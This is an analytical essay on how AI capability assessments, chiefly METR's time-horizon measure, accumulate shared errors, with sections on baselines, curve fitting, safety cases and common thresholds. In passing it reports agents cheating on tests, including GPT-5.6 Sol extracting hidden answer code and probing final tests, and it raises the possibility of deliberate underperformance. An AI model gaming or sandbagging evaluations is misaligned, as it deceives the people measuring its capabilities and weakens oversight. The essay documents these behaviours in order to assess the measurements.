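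Birge's explanation was that a precise experiment begins with many instrumental faults, which push the result away from the accepted value. The investigator looks for these faults until the result comes close to that value and then stops, so any remaining faults stay in the result. Isaac adds that Birge probably contributed to the problem. Birge had divided the most influential set of observations into good and bad ones and based its margin of error, 6 km/s, on the good ones. Using all the observations would have more than doubled the margin, putting the modern value only about 1.3 standard deviations away.

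Radar helped to expose the error. During the Second World War, British engineers guiding bombers by radar found that their distance measurements were more accurate when they assumed a higher speed of light. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting a similar American system for surveying, published a value of 299,792.4 km/s in 1949. Mary Jane Camplair's separate analysis for the US Army Map Service implied 299,792.3 km/s.

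If knowing the expected answer draws results together, laboratories that don't know it should disagree more. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, including many from exercises in which laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected value or each other's results. In these blind exercises, 12% of pairs differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty. The figure was 6.2% for a subset in which national laboratories compared measurement standards, and 2.4% in particle physics. Normally distributed errors would give less than one in a million. The pattern fits Birge's explanation but doesn't establish it, because the blind exercises covered very different subjects, including toxicology and the genetic contamination of food.

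AI assessors could make Birge's mistake without sharing tasks or staff if they knew what others had found and checked surprising results more closely than expected ones. METR's November estimate is some evidence against this, since it was well above what its own team had expected.

Physicists could also keep remeasuring the speed of light with better instruments because it stayed the same, whereas AI models and the ways people work with them change within months. Researchers may later reanalyse the records of how much AI sped up Anthropic's work in October 2026, but they will not be able to repeat the measurement. The closest equivalent to the radar engineers would be people who use AI for research and notice that their projects are finishing much sooner than the assessments imply, or no sooner than before.

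### Safety arguments with two legs

Safety engineers often have to judge a system before it has any record of failures, which puts them in a position closer to that of AI assessors. One approach is to support a safety claim with two separate lines of argument, or "legs". The safety case for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had one leg about the quality of the design process and another about direct evaluation of the finished system. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) works out how much confidence a second leg can add.

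Each leg of a safety argument consists of evidence and the assumptions that make the evidence relevant. For example, if a protection system responds correctly to 4,603 test demands in a row, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. This assumes that the tests represent real use. If the engineers are only 99% sure of that assumption, the chance that the claim is false could be as high as about 2%, instead of 1%. More tests of the same kind would reduce the doubt due to limited testing, but not the doubt about whether the tests represent real use.

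Let α be the chance that the claim is false even though a leg's evidence is favourable and its assumptions hold, and let p be the chance that its assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are. For one leg:

chance that the claim is false ≤ α(1 − p) + p

With two equally good legs, the claim loses all support only if both sets of assumptions are false. If r is the chance of that, and two sound legs get no more credit than one, then:

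chance that the claim is false ≤ α(1 − r) + r

The table shows the resulting confidence when α and p are both 0.1.

| Argument | Chance that all the assumptions fail | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One leg | 0.1 | 81% |
| Two legs whose assumptions always fail together | 0.1 | 81% |
| Two legs with partly related assumptions | 0.05 | 85.5% |
| Two legs with independent assumptions | 0.01 | 89.1% |
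| Two legs whose assumptions never fail together | 0 | 90% |

Combining different kinds of evidence can give higher confidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood combine testing, which gives 81% confidence alone, with a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, which gives 90% alone. Together they give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent. If the assumptions always fail together, the formula gives 90%, so the tests add nothing to the proof.

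Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is unlikely even here. If engineers discovered that their tests did not represent real use, they would also have reason to doubt their specification. Engineers might be able to choose two sets of assumptions that are less likely to fail together than if they were independent, but each leg would then probably need more evidence. All of this is hard to quantify. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) offer a newer method in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, based on how an argument breaks its main claim into smaller ones.

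In one type of two-legged argument listed by Bloomfield and Littlewood, two teams analyse exactly the same evidence without communicating. METR's work on Anthropic's internal data resembles this, except that METR also interviewed the company's staff. Both teams depend on the data being complete. For that assumption r equals p, so the second leg adds no protection.

METR's tests of public models are a better second source of evidence because they don't depend on Anthropic's records. They could still be wrong in the same way as Anthropic's own tests if both rely on the assumption that success on well-specified tasks predicts success at open-ended research. People who have worked together may share that assumption without writing it down, which would make it hard for an outsider to estimate the correlation r.

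## How the time horizon is calculated and where errors enter

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI autonomy that relies on well-specified tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and used the results to estimate the task length at which each agent would succeed half the time.

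Other assessors who quote this number without repeating the work behind it also take on any errors that METR made in choosing tasks, timing people, running agents or fitting the curve.

### Choosing the tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. The largest, HCAST, supplied 97 software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven problems in machine-learning research, each rated at eight hours. Kwa and colleagues added the other 66, which are single steps of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds, to measure models as weak as GPT-2. One nine-minute task in the suite is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

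In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, dropped 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, tasks were easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors.

A computer scores every task, so each one needs a clear right answer or a target score. The tasks also involve no colleagues, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on the messier ones even when the tasks took humans the same time. The horizon therefore probably overstates the length of ordinary work tasks an agent can complete. A separate study listed in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' code changes that had passed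 the automatic tests.

Automatic scoring causes a second problem, because developers can train models on anything that a computer can grade. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, works best on such tasks. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR, says that results on gradable tasks will overestimate real-world performance unless evaluators can build tasks more realistic than those developers use for training, which is hard.

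METR keeps most of the tasks private, but the subjects of the HCAST tasks are public. In the original suite, only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that the leading models' horizons passed through in 2025. Many tasks of about that length are hacking contests or machine-learning exercises. A developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on similar problems without seeing METR's versions. This could also happen unintentionally, since developers already want their models to be good at these subjects.

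### Timing people

The people METR times, whom it calls "baseliners", made more than 800 attempts for the original paper, totaling 2,529 hours. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful times. With two successes, for example, it multiplies the times together and takes the square root. An ordinary average would give more weight to slow attempts and raise the lengths by about 25%.

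The baseliners were skilled but new to each problem. On some issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained that code. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of published estimates, therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer. Anyone who interprets it as two hours of an expert's normal work will overestimate what the agent can do.

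METR also leaves out failed attempts, which has the opposite effect. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes more than six hours. Kwa explains that people often failed for unrelated reasons, but acknowledges that counting the failures would increase the measured lengths.

When METR has no time from a successful human attempt at a task, it relies on an estimate. This is most common for long tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. In a 2026 re-analysis for METR, Alexander Barry found that about 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four.

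These errors make the longest recorded times too long on average, because a task can end up among the longest either because it really is long or because someone overestimated it. Strong models then get credit for solving longer tasks than they did. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the data, observing the effect and extrapolating backwards. The correction lowered the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but Barry could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

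### Running the agents

METR turns a model into an agent by connecting it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and lets it take one step after another. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent about six times on each of the other tasks (eight in the original paper), up to a limit on time and on how much text the model can process.

A poor scaffold or a tight limit makes the horizon too short, because the agent fails at tasks that the model could have done. METR saw this kind of effect when it replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly worse on the same tasks, and o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes. Three other models showed no significant difference.

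Six runs of one task also give far less information than one run of each of six separate tasks, because an agent that fails a task once will usually fail it again. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that if an agent's runs were independent, all its attempts at a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%.

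Agents can also cheat by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the instructions forbid. METR searches for cheating with language models and keywords, has people review the suspicious runs, and normally counts cheating as failure. This avoids crediting the agent with work it did not do, but it can make the horizon too short, because an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

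### Fitting the curve

METR assumes that an agent's odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) depend on the human time t in this way:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1, or a 50% chance. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the agent's results most probable, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

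Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 for the short tasks and 1/4 for the long ones. The odds fall by the same factor of 16 that the length rises, so β is 1 and h is 4 hours. The curve predicts success rates of 67% for two-hour tasks and 33% for eight-hour tasks.

Suppose the suite has only five 16-hour tasks and the agent solved one of them. The next table shows how much small changes in the data would move the horizon.

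| Change to the example | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 4 hours |
| Every task really takes people half the recorded time | 2 hours |
| The 16-hour tasks really take 8 hours | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| The agent solves two of the five 16-hour tasks | About 8 hours 30 minutes |
| Half the runs on 16-hour tasks count as successes because of cheating | 16 hours |

METR uses bootstrapping to show the uncertainty. It draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its own data, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This interval shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. The method assumes the human times are exact, and it cannot reveal a fault that all the tasks share.

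Kwa and colleagues warn that errors in the horizons are "highly correlated between models", so they trust the trend more than any one model's horizon.

Anyone who quotes METR's time horizon estimate relies on a figure that contains all of these errors. An assessor that ran the same tasks with its own scaffold would avoid only a few of them.

| Source of error | Likely effect on the horizon | Would a new run of the same tasks remove it? |
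|---|---|---|
| Tidy tasks with automatic scoring | Too long as a guide to ordinary work | No |
| Baseliners who are new to the problem | Too long compared with experts' working time | No |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | Too short | No |
| Estimated human times | Either way; probably too long for the best models | No |
| Few long tasks | Either way | No |
| Public tasks and subjects | Too long | No |
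| Cheating | Depends on how the assessor counts it | Partly |
| Weak elicitation | Too short | Yes, if the new scaffold is better |

Most of the errors that a new run would repeat make models look too capable, so assessors who share the suite are more likely to raise a false alarm together than to miss a danger together. Weak elicitation is more dangerous because it can hide a model's capabilities, but it is also the error a second evaluator is most likely to find. This balance could change if models learned to underperform deliberately in tests, because that would affect every assessor's runs.

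### The top of the scale

METR estimated in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes of having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. The enlarged task suite gave an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a narrower interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours.

The improvement did not last long. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described the new suite as "now nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. In May it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are that long. With so few tasks, one extra success can change the result by hours, as in the worked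 example.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the final tests would check. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated runs with cheating.

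| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that it was not far ahead of existing models. OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores, so METR's conclusion came to depend more on the developer once its own test stopped giving a clear answer.

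In METR's latest statement on the problem, an update dated 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues write in the title that research-relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the updated suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Longer tasks allow the suite to measure longer time horizons, but timing people on them is expensive. That is why METR had so few human times for the long tasks it already used, and any estimates it makes for tasks lasting days or weeks will be harder to check.

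### Other curves for the same data

Until 3 March 2026, a term in METR's calculation that was meant to stop the curves from fitting the data too closely mistakenly made them all slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so their horizons came out too long. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The error was small compared with the intervals, but every assessment that had quoted the figures shared it, however careful the rest of the assessment was.

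Barry's re-analysis followed this discovery and tested other choices that METR might reasonably have made. One problem was that models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The standard curve gives these failures almost no probability, so it becomes shallower to fit them. When Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

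Barry then fitted about ten alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures and curves with no fixed shape. Reasonable choices of curve reduced recent horizon estimates by up to 35%. The new estimates usually stayed inside METR's intervals, but those intervals are so wide that this is only weakly reassuring. Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction.

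Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases on METR's graph.

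Their curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard one. The two curves differed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era, and nearly coincided for the strongest models. They also calculated a general ability score for each model that does not depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's method therefore seems to rank models well by ability on this suite, even if the hours it assigns them are wrong.

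*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, tested the human times, allowing for the small number of attempts per task, failed attempts and tasks that nobody had completed. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%, and counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

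All three re-analyses use METR's tasks and results, so their agreement cannot show that the tasks represent AI research. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly assume that the tasks are representative and that human time is a meaningful, well-measured quantity, and ask only how human time relates to difficulty.

### Can the trend survive bad baselines?

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. No model in the original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks, which Witkin thinks should have been the main result. Witkin also checked 35 of the HCAST task families and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks without solutions, so models might have seen these in training.

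Barry found that removing the public tasks, which make up about 15% of Time Horizon 1.1, usually changed a model's horizon by only 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that difference came from RE-Bench, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Memorised answers therefore don't seem to explain most of the results, though removing public tasks would not detect training on similar problems.

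Witkin mainly criticizes the human baselines. METR's employees recruited the baseliners mostly through their own professional networks, and each task had only about three successful attempts. METR paid baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, so people who worked slowly earned more. It also offered bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task could win the speed bonus. Witkin concludes that the recorded times are too long and that their uncertainty is too large for any confidence interval to capture.

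ErnestScribbler's figures partly support this. Random variation among a few baseliners widens the intervals only slightly, so the small number of attempts is less damaging than Witkin suggests. But if the whole group was slow, perhaps because of the pay or because they lacked context, every horizon would be too long and the intervals would not reflect the error.

METR argues in its defence that the trend matters more than the level. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a rate that a constant error would not affect. Witkin replies that the error may vary with the length of the task. An expert can't choose a file from a list much faster than a newcomer can, but might need only one hour for a task that takes a newcomer eight. Horizons would then have grown more slowly than measured.

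A rough calculation shows how much errors in the human times could matter. In the original paper, GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. Suppose the human times are right for GPT-2 but 18 times too long for o3, the largest gap that METR found between contractors and its own staff. The true horizon for o3 would then be about 6 minutes, still about 180 times GPT-2's, and the doubling time would lengthen from 7 months to about 11.

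The recent trend is less certain. With Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, about a 90-fold increase. The same error in the longest tasks would reduce this to about 5-fold and lengthen the doubling time from 131 days to roughly a year. The error is unlikely to differ that much between short and long tasks, because the times for short tasks are inflated too. In recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. But even a much smaller error would matter to someone trying to tell whether AI progress had recently sped up.

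Some people at METR share this concern. Kwa cites a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that misjudging the length of long tasks could distort the measured acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which the public data cannot confirm or rule out. The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR enlarged its task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimate for GPT-4 fell and the one for GPT-5 rose.

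### Similar trends in other fields

In a note, Kwa accepts many of the limitations that critics raise: horizons are imprecise, the tasks are cleaner than real work, and a 10% difference between two models means little. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that people can hand over to AI. Kwa still defends the long-run trend on software and research tasks, and METR has looked for the same trend elsewhere.

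In a follow-up study of other fields, METR found that time horizons grew exponentially, as in software, but differed greatly in length. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. A reader commenting on Witkin's essay cited this study against critics who had expected the exponential trend only in software.

Witkin puts little weight on such support and calls the other benchmarks AI researchers rely on "even more compromised than METR's". If they also consist of tidy problems that a computer can grade, developers will have trained their models on similar problems, and progress will look too fast on all the benchmarks. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting human time from models' results, also questions the human times in the follow-up, objecting that METR's estimates for other fields depend on rules of thumb for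 each benchmark and strong assumptions about the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found human time to be a poor guide to whether a model would succeed at video understanding.

The objection holds for faults that the benchmarks share, but they don't share all of them. Neither slow contractors on HCAST tasks nor leaked HCAST solutions can explain exponential growth in mathematics. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that the growth is not limited to METR's suite, but much weaker evidence of its speed. Kwa and colleagues had already applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues whose difficulty other people had estimated. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's suite for models of the same period. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates for the easiest issues were too low, which would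 make the growth look faster than it was.

Neither side of this exchange can settle how far the trend applies to work that a computer cannot grade. Evaluators would have to change how the tasks are scored as well as their subject. METR has done this on a small scale by having people judge agents' work as a whole, and the agents did substantially worse than under automatic scoring. Repeating this with several generations of models would show whether their performance on such work is also growing exponentially or whether the gap is widening.

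## Which tests and thresholds the assessors share

Assessors usually supplement the time horizon with evidence from machine-learning problems, coding benchmarks, indexes that combine many benchmarks, and surveys of developers' staff. Some of this evidence overlaps because assessors often use one another's results.

The table below covers five assessors, including Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. "Own" means the assessor made the test and measured the result. "Rerun" means it ran a test someone else had made, and "cited" means it used a result someone else had measured. Where the table shows a dash, the assessor may still have used that evidence.

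| Evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI | METR | UK AI Security Institute | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's agent tests, including the time horizon | Cited | – | Own | Cited | – |
| RE-Bench | – | – | Own, as part of the time horizon | – | – |
| Time horizons for cyberattacks | – | – | – | Own | – |
| In-house research or work tasks | Own | – | Own; also cited Anthropic's results | – | Own |
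| Coding and other benchmarks | Own and rerun | Scores supplied to METR | Own, with Epoch; also cited OpenAI's scores | – | Own, with METR |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, or Anthropic's version | Rerun of Epoch's method, partly on its own benchmarks | – | Cited Anthropic's scores and re-analysed them | – | Own |
| Staff surveys | Own | – | Cited Anthropic's; also held interviews | – | – |

METR produced or used the evidence in every row except the one on cyberattacks, partly because it both tests models itself and reviews developers' work.

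RE-Bench has seven eight-hour problems in machine-learning research, such as making a piece of training code run faster, and an agent's score depends on how far it gets. Because METR's time-horizon suite includes these problems, an assessor who reported both a model's time horizon and its RE-Bench score would be counting the same seven tasks twice. According to METR, the original suite had only 14 tasks rated at eight hours or more, so RE-Bench supplied half of them.

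### Citations, reruns and new measurements

A citation adds no new evidence about what an AI model can do. An assessor who quotes a time horizon published by METR would quote the same number whether or not METR had measured it correctly, so the quotation should not change a reader's confidence in that number.

METR's trend is widely cited. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large survey of the science. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also quotes it. Finding the trend in both places and on METR's website doesn't independently confirm it, because all three report the same measurement.

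An assessor who reruns another's tasks adds a little independent evidence. Suppose that 80% of the variance in a time-horizon estimate comes from the tasks and the human completion times, and the rest from running the agent. Two assessors who share the tasks and human times then have errors with a correlation of 0.8, and together they provide as much evidence as 1.1 independent assessors. If they built separate task suites and the correlation fell to 0.4, they would provide as much as 1.4. If one assessor only cites the other's result, the correlation is 1 and the citation adds no independent evidence.

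Epoch and METR jointly developed the coding suite *MirrorCode*, with funding from METR, to find out whether AI can do programming tasks that take people weeks. If both organisations cite its results, they are not citing two separate measurements.

Many assessments mix new measurements with borrowed ones. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns Anthropic's February risk report, drew its public evidence from that report, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, early MirrorCode results and general impressions of the model. METR's earlier time horizons also informed its view. Anthropic gave METR a private document with an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's agreement is new evidence to the extent that it came from MirrorCode, the time horizons and its own impressions, since the rest of the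 review checked Anthropic's reasoning using facts that Anthropic supplied.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (37, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*) into one score for each model. Because the benchmarks vary in difficulty, the index can still separate strong models that have reached the top of the easier ones.

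Combining benchmarks dilutes a fault in any one of them, such as leaked answers, but does not remove faults that most of them share. If the errors of 37 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.3, they would be equivalent to about three independent benchmarks, by the formula for the effective number. The true correlation is unknown, but training models on computer-graded problems could inflate scores on most of the benchmarks.

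Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch's index from public and internal benchmarks. Its scores are therefore not comparable with Epoch's, and outsiders cannot reproduce the internal part. METR's public estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled rests mainly on Anthropic's version, so METR's and Anthropic's estimates of the pace draw on the same set of scores.

The estimate also depends on how the analyst uses those scores. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it compared the index's recent growth with its earlier growth. The ratio was 1.86 if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz points out that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no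 lasting change of pace.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations that METR offered for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case the figure of 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case the scores for its models, and so the figure of 1.9, may be the better guide.

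### AISI's time horizons for cyberattacks

AISI publishes its own time horizons for cyberattacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. AISI follows essentially the same steps as METR, from giving each task a human completion time to resampling tasks and runs to estimate the uncertainty.

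AISI used its own tasks and its own figures for how long they take people. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Unlike METR, it concentrates on the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. AISI mentions METR only as a comparison, but the two methods are so similar that AISI's estimates are best regarded as results of METR's method on new tasks.

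In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. A slow contractor on one of METR's tasks or a leaked METR solution could not have affected AISI's cyber estimate, so the similarity is evidence that METR's trend does not come from faults specific to its task suite.

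The match was recent, though, as AISI's estimate three months earlier had been 8 months, nearly twice METR's figure. Any fault in the method would also affect both bodies. Witkin suspects that newcomers take much longer than insiders on the long tasks in METR's suite but not on the short ones. AISI's suite could have the same problem. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and little data on how long people take to complete them.

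Two other cyber studies explicitly use METR's method. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an earlier study that applied it to five benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research used the method with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

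All four doubling times lie between 4 and 6 months. They support the claim that horizons on self-contained software and security tasks have been doubling within half a year, because a mistake in one suite would be unlikely to produce the same pace in the others. They are much weaker evidence about AI research, because the four bodies have varied their tasks only within a narrow range of subjects and all measure difficulty by how long a task takes a person.

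### Shared testing software

Assessors also share the software that runs the tests. METR switched from Vivaria to AISI's Inspect in January 2026. Inspect is free, and METR calls it widely adopted. Such software sets up each task, connects the model to its tools and records what happens. A bug in it could affect every assessor that uses it, even if they all wrote different tasks.

When METR changed its software, it measured the effect by running five models on the original suite under both systems, Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o's estimated horizon fell, as o3's did, going from 9.2 minutes to 6. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164, although its task scores did not differ significantly. Average scores were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant on only three tasks.

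On the enlarged suite the two systems almost agreed.

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| o3 | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes between its old and new estimates, and that most came from the new tasks and random variation. Sharing Inspect therefore seems much less serious than sharing a task suite. However, METR's comparison can't rule out a mistake common to both systems, and it covered models that are now old. An agent that works for days and manages other agents demands more of the software than GPT-4o did.

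Assessors who share a program can still choose different settings, and the settings can matter more than the program. In another study of cyber tasks, AISI found that raising the token limit meaningfully increased time horizons, so earlier estimates with lower limits were probably too low. If every assessor chose a tight limit to save money, all their estimates would be too low. AISI keeps its limit at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and warns that the resulting estimates understate what the models can do.

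METR and AISI borrow from each other. METR uses AISI's software, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions that AISI had used a METR dataset to test how reliably automated monitors detect model behaviour that undermines tests. If the dataset's examples of such behaviour left out some form of cheating, AISI's test of the monitors would leave it out too.

### Where the thresholds come from

METR also helped create the policies that assessors apply. It writes that it prototyped an approach in which developers plan their safeguards around measured capabilities, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. It has continued to advise companies on these policies. In the three months that its 2025 progress report covers, METR also tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

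This common origin explains why the policies have a similar form. In each, the developer names a dangerous ability, decides how to recognise it and commits to stronger safeguards once a model has it. The definitions still differ between companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR influenced the general approach but did not necessarily choose either company's wording.

A reviewer and a developer fully share a definition when the reviewer applies the developer's own. METR did this in its November review, when it asked whether Anthropic's July models had reached Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That was a reasonable question for a review of the company's report, but the review did not settle whether the threshold was in the right place.

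A badly placed threshold can lead assessors to agree on the wrong verdict. Suppose AI has made research 1.7 times as fast. One assessor estimates the speed-up from benchmarks and another from project records. Their errors are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 0.2. If both use a threshold of 2, each has a 93% chance of reporting "below", and both will do so 87% of the time. If stronger safeguards are needed once the speed-up reaches 1.5, the assessors will usually agree on a verdict that leaves people without the protection they need, although neither has made an unusual measurement error. More precise tests would make this agreement more likely.

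A shared threshold can also hide disagreement. In an informal poll with 130 responses, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of 2, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Ryan Greenblatt, now at METR, calculated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times. Both results are below the threshold of 2, so both support the verdict that Anthropic had not reached it. But Greenblatt's calculation puts Anthropic much closer to the threshold than Anthropic's own does.

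The choice of baseline matters in the same way. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Todd notes that Epoch dates a new, faster trend in its index to early 2024, so progress may already have been fast during METR's comparison period. An assessor who agreed with METR about how quickly models are improving now, but used an earlier baseline, could find that the pace of progress had more than doubled.

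Most of these policies apply their thresholds to individual models, so assessors who follow them could all miss a danger that builds up across a company. Anthropic's threshold partly avoids this because it also covers the company's pace of progress. In 2025, METR also planned to look beyond individual models by assessing the risk of losing control for each company as a whole and then combining the results for the industry.

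If assessors abandoned common definitions and each defined "automated AI research" in its own way, a reader could not tell whether two of them disagreed about the model or about what the term means. An assessor can avoid much of the problem with a shared threshold by publishing its estimate alongside the verdict. A reader who knows that two assessors estimated 1.2 and 1.9 can apply a different threshold, which is impossible if both published only "below".

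### Separate tests with different answers

Assessors also have their own tests, and the results sometimes differ. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks but only about 3 hours in Lyptus Research's cyber study. The tests differed in subject and computing budget, so both numbers could be right. Still, an assessor who saw only one result would get a very different impression of the model depending on which it was.

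Even choosing more tasks from the same collection can change time horizon estimates. When METR added more HCAST tasks to its suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. An assessor who built a new suite, covering other subjects and timing other people, could have produced estimates even further from METR's original figures.

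Larger differences appear when people judge the work, as METR's researchers did when they found AI-designed evaluations useless. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended work and welcomed the shift to more creative evaluations.

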